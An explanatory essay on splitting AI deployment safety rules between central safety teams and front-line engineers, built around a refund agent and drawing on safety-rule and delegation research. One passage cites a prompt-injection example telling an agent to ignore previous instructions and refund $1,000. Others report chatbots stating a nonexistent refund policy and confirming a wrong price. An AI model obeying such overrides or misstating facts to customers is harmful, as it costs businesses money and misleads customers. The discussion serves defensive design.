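# Dividing AI deployment safety rules between central safety teams and front-line engineering teams

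## What is divided, and between whom?

Companies that deploy AI systems need safety rules covering what a system may do, what data and tools it may access, and when a person has to step in. A central safety team and front-line teams commonly share this work. The central team sits outside the product line and sets or enforces safety rules for the whole organisation. A front-line team is the engineers, product staff and on-call responders who build, run and change one system. Deployment means putting an AI system to use, inside the company or for customers, and includes later changes to its tools, instructions and safeguards, even a one-line edit to the instructions six months after launch.

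### The refund agent

Suppose a retailer has a customer-support assistant, built on a large language model, that only answers questions about orders and returns. The retailer now wants it to pay refunds of up to $100 a case by itself. That would make the assistant an agent, which OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, defines as a system that completes tasks for a user with a high degree of independence. In the guide, an agent's basic parts are a model, tools the model can call and written instructions. OpenAI considers refund approval well suited to agents because it involves exceptions and context that a fixed checklist handles badly.

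Before the first refund goes out, people at the retailer have to decide:

- whether the company may use the model for this job at all
- which tools the agent gets
- how large a refund it may pay without a person's approval
- how its instructions read
- what the company monitors
- who answers the alerts
- who may switch the agent off

Whether to use the model at all depends largely on how serious a mistake would be. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), tells companies to weigh how much error the business can tolerate and how easily someone could reverse what the agent does. IMDA adds that ordinary fixed-step software may be better for some jobs. The choice of tools to give the model then makes its potential mistakes more or less serious. Furnished Finder, a rental-listings company described in TechTarget's *Autonomous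 service still needs a human handoff*, started its assistant on basic questions and is now considering account lookup and, after that, account changes such as updating a listing's calendar. The retailer is similarly progressing from reading an order record to moving money.

The refund limit involves several choices, though it looks like the simplest item on the list. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, so someone has to decide what counts as large and how much confidence is enough. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?*, a trade article about a mistaken refund, warns that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss. A cap per case may therefore need a daily cap as well.

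It also matters where the limit is written. If the retailer writes it only into the agent's instructions, the payment system will still pay $5,000 when the agent requests it. A customer may try to cause such a payment. OpenAI illustrates its safeguards with a message that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. ITWeb therefore recommends that the connected systems enforce spending limits, and IMDA gives similar advice about human approvals, because an agent can bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its prompt. If the product team edits the instructions and the finance department controls the payment system, the group that chooses the limit cannot enforce it without the other group's help.

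Whoever words an objective is also making safety policy, perhaps without meaning to. ITWeb gives the example of "Resolve customer complaints quickly", which sounds clear in a meeting but leaves the main decisions open. It could mean explaining the returns policy, sending a replacement or giving a refund, and it includes no guidance on what to do when speed conflicts with fraud prevention.

Monitoring, alerts and the off switch matter once something has gone wrong, even if the assistant has only given a bad answer. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The airline at first refused to honour the policy, and according to Call Centre Helper's *What High-Profile AI Blunders Can Teach Us*, a tribunal then ordered it to compensate the passenger. An agent with a refund tool could have paid out under that policy before anyone at the airline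 had heard of it. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its support agent. A mistyped email had quoted a customer $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48, and the agent confirmed the wrong price when the customer asked. Someone at the company had the authority to take the agent offline. ITWeb suggests that companies identify that person in advance by walking through an imagined failure and asking who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can suspend the agent.

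### Five powers

The decisions above involve five different powers, and a company can give each one to a different group. The refund agent may therefore have no single person or team "in charge of safety." The table shows one possible arrangement for the retailer.

| Power | In the refund example | A possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule | Setting the $100 limit | Central safety team |
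| Applying it | Judging whether a claim meets the returns policy and falls under the limit | The agent itself; support staff for larger claims |
| Granting exceptions | Allowing the agent to pay $140 because the courier lost the parcel | Support manager |
| Checking compliance | Comparing a sample of past refunds with the policy | Internal auditor |
| Stopping and restarting | Turning the refund tool off, and later on again | On-call engineer stops; central safety team approves the restart |

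The last row combines two rights. Stop authority is the right to halt a system or a release without asking permission, and restart authority is the right to approve resumption after a halt. A company might give stop authority to everyone on the support floor and restart authority to two people.

The power to grant exceptions tends to get too little attention. If the support manager can waive the $100 limit whenever a customer is angry enough, the support manager controls the limit in practice, even if the policy names someone else as its owner. If nobody near the customer can waive it, every unusual case has to be escalated, meaning passed to someone with more authority or knowledge, while the customer waits. Checking is a separate power because assurance is an independent check that rules exist, that people and systems follow them, and that they work, so a team can't provide it by checking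 its own refunds.

Dayos, a company that sells business-automation software, provides an example of divided powers. It replaced its own IT help-desk system with an AI agent, and IMDA published its account of the change. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, by proposing a fix and adjusting it until the user is satisfied. No engineer takes part, but a designated reviewer audits a selection of these tickets every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and a qualified engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos therefore set the rules through its scoring exercise, the agent and engineers apply them, and a reviewer checks some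 of the tickets the agent handles without an engineer. The company reported saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gave no error rate, so the case does not show how safe this division is.

Splitting powers also creates gaps in responsibility. In ITWeb's example, an agent pays a refund within seconds, and the finance department later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and the customer never returned the item. The person who configured the agent, the team that connected it to the payment system and the manager who approved its use could each hold the others responsible. The technical staff may have assumed that the business had approved the agent's behaviour, and the business may have assumed that the technology would block anything improper. ITWeb recommends a named business owner, a form of what risk managers call a risk owner.

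### Rules, standards, goals and actions

The instructions that pass between the groups also differ in kind, which affects who ends up deciding. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes legal commands by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court or other authority works out what it required in the case. For example, "Pay no refund above $100 without a person's approval" is a rule, and "Take reasonable care not to pay fraudulent claims" is a standard.

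In a retailer, staff rather than a judge decide what the standard requires. The support manager decides what reasonable care meant for a particular claim, and an auditor may decide differently a month later. When the retailer gives the instruction to an AI agent, the model makes the first judgement on every claim.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed an instruction is as a separate question from timing. A rule can be a single line or a table with a row for every product the retailer sells, and a fifty-page policy can consist mostly of standards.

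Safety researchers use another classification, by how much room an instruction leaves to the people who must follow it. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, a paper on what governments can learn from workplace safety rules, take it from work that Hale and Swuste published in 1998:

- A goal rule fixes an outcome and leaves the method open. Their examples run from a cap of 200 tons a year on the mercury a factory may release into the air to "drive safely". For the refund agent it might be that mistaken refunds stay below 1% of all refunds each month.
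- A process rule prescribes how to arrive at the right behaviour, for instance by assessing the risks before starting any new task. The retailer might require the product team to test each new tool on old claims and write down what could go wrong.
- An action rule prescribes the behaviour, as when everyone on a construction site must wear an approved hard hat. The retailer's version could be that the agent refuses claims made more than 30 days after purchase.

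The two classifications overlap but do not match. The mercury limit is a goal, and it is also a rule in Kaplow's sense because anyone can know the permitted amount in advance. "Drive safely" is a goal and a standard. Hale and colleagues observe that people given a vague goal must decide what it means before finding a way to comply, while people given a measurable goal only have to find a way to comply. Even an action rule leaves a little to interpret. On the building site, someone must decide whether "personnel" includes visitors, and the retailer must decide whether its 30 days run from the order or from the delivery.

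Someone has to turn every goal into action. Hale and colleagues argue that if no one higher up supplies an action rule, the people facing the risk must formulate one themselves at each moment, which takes time, motivation, competence and authority. On this view a company always has action rules and chooses only the level at which people write them. A central safety team that gives the refund team a goal has therefore delegated writing the action rules to that team. If the refund team simply copies the goal into the agent's instructions, it leaves that work to the model.

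The types of rule also differ in how well they work in cases their writers did not foresee. Covering the same ground takes more action rules, and these have more exceptions, including some in which following the rule is dangerous. Goals and process rules have fewer exceptions, but they leave people less certain about what to do and give inspectors less to check. Hale and colleagues propose these claims as postulates based on earlier studies of the classification, so they are better read as reasoned expectations than as measurements.

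If the refund agent sends a $90 payment and the payment system times out, an automatic retry would stay within the $100 limit but might pay the customer twice, since the first payment may have gone through. This is a novel situation, a case that existing rules do not cover or for which they give a plainly wrong answer. A goal such as "avoid mistaken refunds" does cover it, provided that whoever applies the goal thinks to check the first payment.

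### The two groups

A central safety team sees many systems at once, so it can know that another product's agent has already failed in the way the refund agent is about to fail. It is also likely to know the law and the company's tolerance for loss, but it knows much less about the refund claims that come in each day. Its members seldom get credit for a product's sales, but they can expect blame for a serious incident. Hale and colleagues describe a similar imbalance among government regulators, who are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily. The comparison holds only in part, because a team inside a company is closer to the product than a regulator is.

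The front-line team knows the details of its particular system, such as which tool fails under load, which customers have found a loophole, and what last week's edit to the instructions changed. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, calls this the level of execution, where people's own actions directly affect whether a hazard occurs and whether anyone controls it. The company tends to reward the team for shipping features, closing complaints and keeping the service up, so safety competes with the team's other aims. IMDA describes the same conflict between two software agents, a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Two departments with those targets would conflict in the same way.

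Which team acts faster depends on the task. An on-call engineer who sees refunds triple overnight can turn off the refund tool in minutes, whereas a committee that meets weekly cannot. But once the central team has built a limit into the payment system, it blocks an oversized refund immediately, without anyone having to step in. The central team is slow mainly at changing its rules, because a change that affects every product needs more people to agree.

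Neither group is as uniform as its label suggests. Finance, legal and security staff may belong to either group or neither, and a summary of IMDA's framework on the legal-news site Mondaq describes an internal split between decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams. The two groups also tend to have different ideas of what a rule is. Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, contrast top-down rules, which bind operators, with bottom-up rules, which skilled operators develop and adapt in their work.

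### Developers and deployers

The division of safety rules differs between a frontier developer, which trains the most capable AI models, and a company like the retailer, which uses someone else's model. The developer decides whether to release a model at all and which safeguards to build into it. Its central team's choices affect every customer who builds on the model, and its product teams work with colleagues who can retrain the model if it behaves in unwanted ways.

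The retailer can do none of that, but it can choose a model, limit the agent's tools, write its instructions and switch it off. IMDA lists reliance on an outside supplier as a risk factor because the company may see and control less of what the agent does. A retailer may also have no central safety team like the developer's, only a compliance officer and a security department that already have other work.

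Some of the retailer's rules will come from outside, and they may fit badly. *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI's advice to companies that build on its models, says that developers should always keep approvals on when they connect an agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for such connections), so that end users can review and confirm every operation. At the retailer, the end user is the customer asking for the refund, who will gladly confirm it. If approval is to guard against fraud, it has to come from the retailer's own staff, and the retailer has to work this out for itself.

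Both kinds of company must settle which powers over a deployed AI system a central safety team should hold and which the front-line team should hold. They must also settle who should decide cases that no existing rule covers, and cases where the existing rule leads to a plainly wrong result.

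## Why do experts and working teams write different safety rules?

Experts usually write safety rules in advance and away from the job. They think about the worst that could happen and want a rule that a new recruit can follow and an inspector can check. A working team bases its rules on jobs it has already done, and changes them when the next job turns out differently. Hale and Borys based their contrast between top-down rules (Model 1) and bottom-up rules (Model 2) on a review of research on workplace safety rules from 1986 onwards.

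### Two models of a safety rule

The top-down and bottom-up models are based on different views of the person doing the work. Top-down rule-makers assume that operators make mistakes and know less than the experts, so a good rule protects operators from their own errors. In the bottom-up view, operators are the experts because they know how complicated the work is, and much of their skill is in adapting rules to circumstances.

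The same act can therefore be a violation under one model and good work under the other. Suppose a support clerk at the retailer gets around the $100 limit to refund $140 for a parcel the courier lost. A top-down manager sees a violation and wants to know why it happened, to prevent it from happening again. A bottom-up manager expects written rules to fail in some cases and asks whether the clerk judged this one well.

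Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, reproduce the strengths and weaknesses that Hale and Borys list for each model. The main ones are these:

| | Top-down rules | Bottom-up rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Inspectors can check written rules; everyone knows the consequences of a violation; novices can follow them easily; a few simple "golden rules" have a proven effect | They draw on operators' experience; they keep changing with the work; they connect general written rules to local routines; they allow for exceptions |
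| Weaknesses | They leave operators nothing to do but obey; managers blame every violation on the violator; rules change only after an accident or a big change in the work; each exception adds another rule to the book | Outsiders cannot see how the rules change; novices find them hard to learn; the organisation neglects the management of its rules; skilled deviation looks the same as careless deviation |

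Experts and working teams disagree about safety rules partly because of novices. A single rule book has to serve both new and experienced staff. Someone in their first week has no routines to adapt and needs somebody else's rules, at least for a while, but a colleague with ten years on the job may find the same rules an obstacle.

Few workplaces follow only one model. Hartley, Dainty and colleagues studied healthcare, construction and logistics for *The fog of work*, using interviews, focus groups and an ethnographer who spent 25 days in each organisation. Top-down rules were more common in controlled environments, while expert workers had more freedom to develop their own practices in environments that kept changing. Delivery drivers combined formal lifting training with tricks learned from colleagues, and whether they asked for help with a heavy item depended on how far away and how busy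 the nearest colleague was.

### Failing to adapt, and adapting badly

Dekker (2003) argued that it is also dangerous to trust experienced people and leave them alone, as bottom-up rule-making can seem to advise. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, whose two models Hale and Borys later developed further, he describes how an operator can stick to a procedure that no longer fits the situation, or depart from it without knowing enough and make things worse. Dekker calls this a double bind, because after an accident the organisation can blame operators for inflexibility if they followed the procedure and for disobedience if they didn't.

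His main example is the 1998 crash of a passenger aircraft near Halifax, Nova Scotia, which killed all 229 people on board. After the crew reported smoke in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about the fuel. The fire spread until the aircraft became uncontrollable.

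The example illustrates the dilemma, but it is weak evidence that adapting would have worked. Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated in its 2003 report on the crash that the crew could not have landed in time even with an immediate emergency descent. Dekker stresses how little the pilots knew about the fire or the time they had left. He also mentions the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, where the firefighters who died were the ones who kept carrying their heavy tools, as their organisation required.

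Managers cannot escape the double bind by being stricter. If a manager responds to a failed improvisation by ordering everyone to follow the procedure, staff will want more evidence before they next depart from it, and an emergency may not leave time to gather it. Fewer people will improvise badly, but more will stick with a failing procedure for too long. Relaxing the rules has the opposite effect. Dekker proposes improving people's judgement about when and how to adapt. For instance, an airline can teach pilots which tasks to drop first when a flight becomes too busy. Dekker concedes that researchers still know little about how to train this skill in general.

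### Practical drift

A gap between rule and practice can also open without anyone deciding to depart from the rule. Scott Snook, an organisational researcher, studied the 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 peacekeepers. He coined the term practical drift for the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a column for safety professionals, describes Snook's account as a cycle of four stages:

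1. Designed. Planners assume that what one unit does will immediately affect the others, and they write rules for the worst case.
2. Engineered. Staff follow the rules, although on most days the units depend on each other much less than the planners assumed.
3. Applied. Staff discover that they can skip some steps without trouble. They start asking colleagues instead of the manual, and the local habit becomes the working rule.
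4. Failed. A rare event makes the units depend on each other again. Each group now acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

This last assumption can make a sensible local habit dangerous. At the retailer, supervisors might start approving large refunds without opening the case, because the first few hundred were all fine. The fraud team might stop sampling large refunds because they assume supervisors review them. Either change might do little harm by itself, but together they mean nobody checks large refunds.

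Dekker adds that drift is hard to notice from inside because managers can easily measure punctuality and customer satisfaction but can hardly measure how much safety margin a shortcut has used up. Every uneventful day also makes the current practice look normal, so the next departure seems small. Tightening the rules after a disaster may start the drift again. After the Black Hawk shootdown, headquarters in Europe sent out new rules in documents several inches thick. According to Leemann's summary, Snook thinks tighter rules leave more room for drift because they suit everyday work even less well.

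Snook developed the theory by reconstructing one disaster, so a company cannot use it to estimate how often drift leads to an accident. Accident statistics don't give that rate either. Dekker cites a study done for an aircraft manufacturer in which pilots' deviation from basic procedure was a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that flights that land safely may contain just as many deviations, which researchers would miss if they looked only at crashes.

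### What happens on ordinary working days

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a Royal Netherlands Air Force squadron, with 55 staff and around 30 aircraft, during its normal work. They asked twelve of the staff what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it, and turned the answers into 33 scenarios in which the squadron's goals conflicted. Those goals were safety, productivity, building expertise and complying with the rules.

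In 22 of the 33 scenarios, staff had developed their own routine. Some of these routines were harmless. Requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so someone had reduced the necessary information to one page. Someone else had combined the digital rule books into one file with shortcuts, because nobody could find the right procedure quickly during training. But 12 of the 22 routines broke a rule or guideline, in one case a flight rule. The rest of the organisation could not see 7 of those 12.

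The routines mostly did what staff wanted. They improved productivity in 19 cases and helped build expertise in 6. Safety improved in 4 cases and became slightly worse in 4 others. Yet the squadron had tested only one routine for new risks, and the only one it had shared with other units was a briefing that explained the rules on the use of force. None had become part of the official rules. The interviewees said they kept quiet largely because of the air force's strict approach to compliance.

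The study is small, and its design favours the routines. The researchers chose the squadron because they thought it was good at inventing such solutions, and asking what makes a job difficult brings up the rules that get in the way rather than the ones that work. They also rated the risks themselves from the staff's descriptions, so a "slight" increase in risk is their estimate, not a figure from accident records. The secrecy is stronger evidence, and it counts against both models. Head office kept relying on rules that staff were not following, while other squadrons could neither copy the good routines nor warn anyone about the bad ones.

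Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, looked more closely at why people break rules. He studied a Dutch factory that made coke, a coal-based fuel, and had an above-average accident rate despite heavy spending on safety. In 1995 he spent a month with the work shifts, and in 1998 he collected 104 questionnaires and 69 interviews. The staff cared about safety. On average, they rated the importance of healthy and safe production at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for maximum profit. They followed most of the rules, and Mascini found three reasons why they broke the others.

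Workers sometimes broke rules because following them was too much trouble. A repairman working near gas pipes had already moved his fire hoses and extinguishers to the next oven when he remembered two bolts he still had to grind. He had a colleague keep watch while he ground them without the equipment. Mascini considers this blameworthy because the man knew the risk and could have complied.

In other cases a superior wanted the rule broken to keep production going. One operator refused to ride in a container meant for scaffold pipes while a crane lowered it into a large tank. His supervisor went down instead and afterwards kept reminding him that it had worked. An employee in this position risks ridicule for refusing and blame if something goes wrong.

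The most common reason Mascini found for not following a rule was that staff thought it was "impossible", meaning too general, far-fetched or even harmful in their situation. A repairman explained that fetching a permit and extinguishers took half an hour, while the weld took two or three minutes and a fire hose was already hanging next to the spot.

People who face a danger every day can stop noticing it, so Mascini compared the operators' opinion with their managers'. The managers usually objected to the violations, but some of them broke the same rules when they did the job themselves. A shipping supervisor always told his staff to turn off the gas, but often left it on when he worked there alone. Either both groups had become overconfident or the rule was unnecessary, and the interviews are not enough to tell which. Mascini also cites a study of power-line electricians who left off some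 of their protective equipment because it blocked their view and slowed their reactions, so following every rule is not always safer.

His findings imply that stricter punishment should work on people who break rules to save effort. It does less for employees whose managers push them into violations, because the managers are the cause. If the rule itself is bad, better enforcement could cause accidents. A company that only counts violations cannot distinguish these three cases.

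### The surgical checklist, adopted and imposed

Hospitals have adopted the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in different ways, which offers a rare chance to compare the effects of introducing similar rules differently. Experts wrote the checklist centrally, so it began as a top-down rule. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

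Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, 3,733 before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. A local investigator at each hospital received data on that hospital's shortcomings and then introduced the checklist to the staff. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

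Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists under pressure from the provincial government, which from 2010 required them to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed, even though the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance.

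One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without holding the conversations the checklist was meant to start. The surgeon Lucian Leape made a similar argument in an editorial published with the Ontario study. This explanation would also fit the view of Hale and colleagues that people treat imposed rules as "not invented here" and at best follow their letter rather than their spirit. The hospitals' self-reported compliance figures cannot show whether this happened.

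But the 2009 study may have overstated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes at the time, or from staff taking more care because they knew researchers were watching. Their hospitals also began with twice Ontario's death rate and included some in poor countries, which left more room to improve. The Ontario study's margin of error runs from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more deaths, which rules out the halving found in 2009 but not a modest benefit.

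The two studies therefore differ in too many ways to prove that adoption saves lives only when it is voluntary. But they give a central safety team good reason to distrust its own compliance figures. If the team requires every product group to complete a pre-launch checklist, it will probably receive completed checklists, but it will still have to find out whether anyone discussed the answers.

### Managing a rule after it exists

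Accident investigators commonly begin by looking for broken rules, and organisations often respond to accidents by writing new ones. Yet Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) found surprisingly little research on how to choose rules, write them and keep them suitable. The second part of Hale and Borys's review proposes a way to do this, drawing on both models. Rules stay explicit and written, as in top-down rule-making, but the process centres on monitoring and adapting them. The people who must follow a rule help to write it and, more importantly, to keep it up to date by regularly discussing it with their direct supervisors, who bring in technical, safety and legal experts.

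According to HSM's trade report *New guidance to help bosses better protect their workforces* (2013), the guidance that Hale and Borys wrote for employers has nine steps. Hale and Borys offered their framework to be tested in the field, so its benefits are still largely unproven. Six stages are enough to show how such a cycle could work for the retailer's $100 refund limit.

The first step is to monitor what people do while nothing is wrong. The retailer's auditor notices pairs of $70 refunds going to the same customer within minutes. The payment log shows the pattern but not the reason, so the support supervisor asks the staff, who explain that when the courier loses a $140 parcel, approval for the full amount takes two days. They have been splitting such claims into two cases, and the refund agent pays each one immediately. This follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. Dekker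 warns against simply ordering people to stop, and if the supervisor does so, the staff may hide the next workaround better.

The supervisor then reviews the deviation with the fraud and legal staff, using Mascini's three reasons. If clerks split claims only to avoid filling in a form, the retailer should enforce the limit. If a manager's response-time target pushes them to do it, the retailer should change the target. Suppose the review instead finds that the approval achieves nothing because the courier has already confirmed the loss. The rule is then wrong for confirmed losses. The review also finds that a dishonest customer could split a false claim in the same way, a danger the clerks had missed.

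Next they rewrite the rule with the clerks' help. The agent may now refund up to $200 if the courier's own records confirm the loss. The payment system adds up all refunds on an order, so splitting a claim no longer works. One clerk points out that the courier sometimes declares a parcel lost and delivers it the next morning, so they add a one-day waiting period. An expert working only from the policy would probably not have known about these late deliveries.

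The engineers test the new rule before it goes live everywhere, a stage the Dutch squadron skipped for all but one of its routines. They run the rule on last year's claims, including those that turned out to be fraudulent, and check which would have been paid. They then apply it to a small share of new claims and look for side effects.

When the retailer publishes the rule, it has to change the payment system, the agent's instructions and the staff handbook together, or the three will contradict each other. The announcement also explains the reason for the rule, so that if the courier's records later become unreliable, a clerk can see that the rule is no longer justified. The supervisor also tells the other teams that use the same payment system, since their staff may have discovered claim-splitting too.

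Finally, the retailer drops the rule that clerks must attach a picture of the tracking page to every lost-parcel claim, because the direct check of the courier's records makes the picture pointless. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues propose that a rule makes no sense unless it helps people to remember the steps of a task, learn the job, work together, plan or judge behaviour. Keeping a pointless rule also does harm. *Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) cites studies of nuclear and railway organisations in which the sheer number of rules made them less effective. Once the rule is gone, the auditor goes back to monitoring, now watching for customers who receive both the refund and the parcel.

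## When does a fixed rule beat judgement, and a central choice a local one?

Writing a detailed safety rule takes more work at the start than writing a standard, but a standard leaves someone to decide what it means in each case. Kaplow built his analysis of legal commands on this difference, and it suggests that a rule takes less work overall once enough cases arise. Whether the central team or the front-line team should choose is a separate question that depends on what each team knows and wants.

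### Counting the cases

Suppose a central safety team must decide which customer records the company's AI systems may read. It could write a rule that marks every type of record as allowed or forbidden. The rule takes 200 hours to write and half an hour to look up each time. Or the team could issue a standard, "read no more than the task needs", with a page of guidance. The standard takes 20 hours to write but 5 hours to apply each time, because an engineer has to think the case through and a reviewer has to check the reasoning.

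The rule takes 180 more hours at the start but saves 4.5 hours per case, so it breaks even after 40 cases. The list will sometimes forbid a harmless record, though, and this calculation leaves out the time engineers will spend working around it. If that time averages 2 hours per case, the saving falls to 2.5 hours and the break-even point rises to 72 cases.

| Number of cases | Rule that fits (hours) | Rule that fits poorly (hours) | Standard (hours) |
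|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 205 | 225 | 70 |
| 40 | 220 | 300 | 220 |
| 72 | 236 | 380 | 380 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,700 | 5,020 |

If the poor fit adds more than 4.5 hours a case, the rule always takes more total time than the standard, however many cases there are. The central team could write a more careful list instead. If this takes 300 hours and cuts the time lost to poor fit to half an hour a case, the careful list takes less total time than the standard after 70 cases. The crude list needs slightly more cases to do so, and in this example it is never the option that takes the least time.

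A standard is better for rare cases. If a type of request will come up only ten times, a rule would take the company 205 hours and a standard 70. New types of request are harder to decide on, because nobody knows whether there will be five cases or five thousand. The central team can start with a standard, record each decision and write a rule if the cases keep coming. If they stop after 20, the company has spent 120 hours, whereas a poorly fitting rule would have taken 250. If they continue, the team can use the record to see which exceptions the rule needs, which should make it quicker to write and a better fit.

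Whether a rule is worth writing depends on how many cases arise during its useful life, which may be short for AI systems. At ten requests a month, the poorly fitting rule takes a little over seven months to break even. If the company replaces the underlying model every six months, and each replacement makes the list obsolete, every list the central team writes will be out of date before it breaks even.

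The central team does the writing, while the front-line teams do most of the work of applying what it wrote. A central team that counts only its own hours will prefer the 20-hour standard even when a thousand cases are coming, leaving everyone else to spend 5,000 hours interpreting it. It may also underestimate poor fit, since it doesn't have to build the workarounds.

Hours don't fully measure safety, however. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Under a standard, an engineer who doesn't have five hours will guess. If wrong guesses add an average of one hour of repairs per case, the poorly fitting rule breaks even after 52 cases instead of 72.

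Some rare cases still deserve a rule. An AI system might start sending customer records to an unknown address only once in five years, but the engineer on call will not have time to reason from a standard. Writing the rule "cut the connection first, then investigate" in advance is worthwhile because of the harm it could prevent, which the table does not include.

### A team that knows more and wants more

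The front-line team usually knows more about its own system, but it may want something slightly different from what the company wants. Who should make the choice depends on these two considerations rather than on the number of cases. Economists study this as delegation from a "principal" to an "agent", called the centre and the team here to avoid confusion with AI agents.

An AI purchasing agent orders office supplies, and someone must set the largest order it may place without a person's approval. Suppose the right limit is equally likely to be any amount between $1,000 and $2,000. The team can see the right limit from its logs and tests, but the centre cannot. On a scale where $1,000 is zero and $2,000 is one, the centre's loss is the square of the error, so a limit that is $100 off gives a loss of 0.01 and one that is $200 off gives a loss of 0.04.

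The team always prefers a limit higher than the right one by an amount b. This is its bias, or how much further it would go than the company if both had the same facts. In a team under pressure to ship, b comes from the launch date, the bonus that depends on it and pressure from customers. Careful, honest engineers can read the same test results as the safety team and conclude that a few hundred dollars more will be fine, when a colleague with no launch to meet would keep the lower limit. The team wants a limit $100 too high when b is 0.1 and $400 too high when b is 0.4.

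The centre has three obvious options:

- It can let the team choose freely. The team then overshoots by b every time, and the loss is b².
- It can choose by itself without the facts. Its best guess is the middle, $1,500, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the team's bias.
- It can set a ceiling and let the team choose anything below it. This is bounded delegation, in which the centre sets limits and the team is free inside them.

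The best ceiling is 1 − b. When the right limit is below 1 − 2b, the ceiling has no effect and the team overshoots by b as before. These cases contribute (1 − 2b) × b² to the average loss. When the right limit is higher, the team stops at the ceiling, and its error is spread evenly between b too high and b too low. These cases add 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3, which is less than the loss under free choice.

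| Arrangement | Average loss if b = 0.1 | Average loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Team chooses freely | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| Centre chooses without the facts | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Team chooses up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.0747 |

The ceiling has the lowest loss in both cases. With a small bias, it sits at $1,900 and affects only a fifth of cases, so the company gets nearly all the benefit of the team's knowledge. With a large bias, it drops to $1,600 and affects four-fifths of them, so the centre makes most of the decisions and the team's knowledge helps only when the right limit is very low. If the centre could choose only between the first two rows, it should delegate as long as b is below about 0.29.

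The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1977 that no other set of permitted choices serves the centre better under these assumptions. Ball and Gao (2023) restate and build on this result in *Benefiting from Bias*. By their general formula, the ceiling should equal the centre's best guess of the right limit in the cases where the ceiling stops the team from going higher. With b at 0.1, those are the cases where the right limit is above $1,800, and the average right limit among them is $1,900.

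In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) extended the analysis well beyond evenly spread possibilities. They found that a single unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. But if the team's bias changes sharply with the facts, the centre may do better to offer only two options, according to earlier work by Melumad and Shibano that Ball and Gao cite. Alonso and Matouschek assume that the centre cannot pay the team according to what it chooses. A company that can stop tying bonuses to launch dates has another remedy, since doing so may reduce b.

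The centre needs a reasonable estimate of b to place the ceiling. Suppose it observes the team in a quiet month, puts b at 0.1 and sets the ceiling at $1,900. A deadline then approaches and b rises to 0.4. The average loss is now 0.102, which is worse than if the centre had picked $1,500 and ignored the team. Overestimating b also increases the loss. A $1,600 ceiling on a team with a bias of only 0.1 triples it, from 0.0087 to 0.027. The centre can estimate b by giving the same test results to engineers from another product and comparing the limits the two groups choose.

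### Asking the team instead

In many companies, the team reports what it knows and the centre then decides, an arrangement the table leaves out. A team that wants a higher limit has a reason to exaggerate, and the centre knows this, so the arrangement may not combine the team's facts with the centre's judgement as well as it seems to.

In the example with b at 0.1, the team can credibly send only two messages, roughly "low" and "high". It says "low" if the right limit is under $1,300, and the centre then picks $1,150, the middle of that range. Otherwise it says "high" and the centre picks $1,650. The centre has to ignore more precise figures, because the team would inflate them if the centre took them at face value. The average loss is 0.031, about three times what the centre would lose by letting the team choose freely. With b at 0.4, not even two messages are credible, and the centre has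 to guess. This calculation follows Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of communication.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, also found more generally that the centre does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as its conflict of interest with the team is not too large relative to its own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the centre worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A team that expects a veto will propose what it thinks will pass, so its proposals contain less of what it knows. A ceiling has less of this effect because the team knows in advance what it may do without approval.

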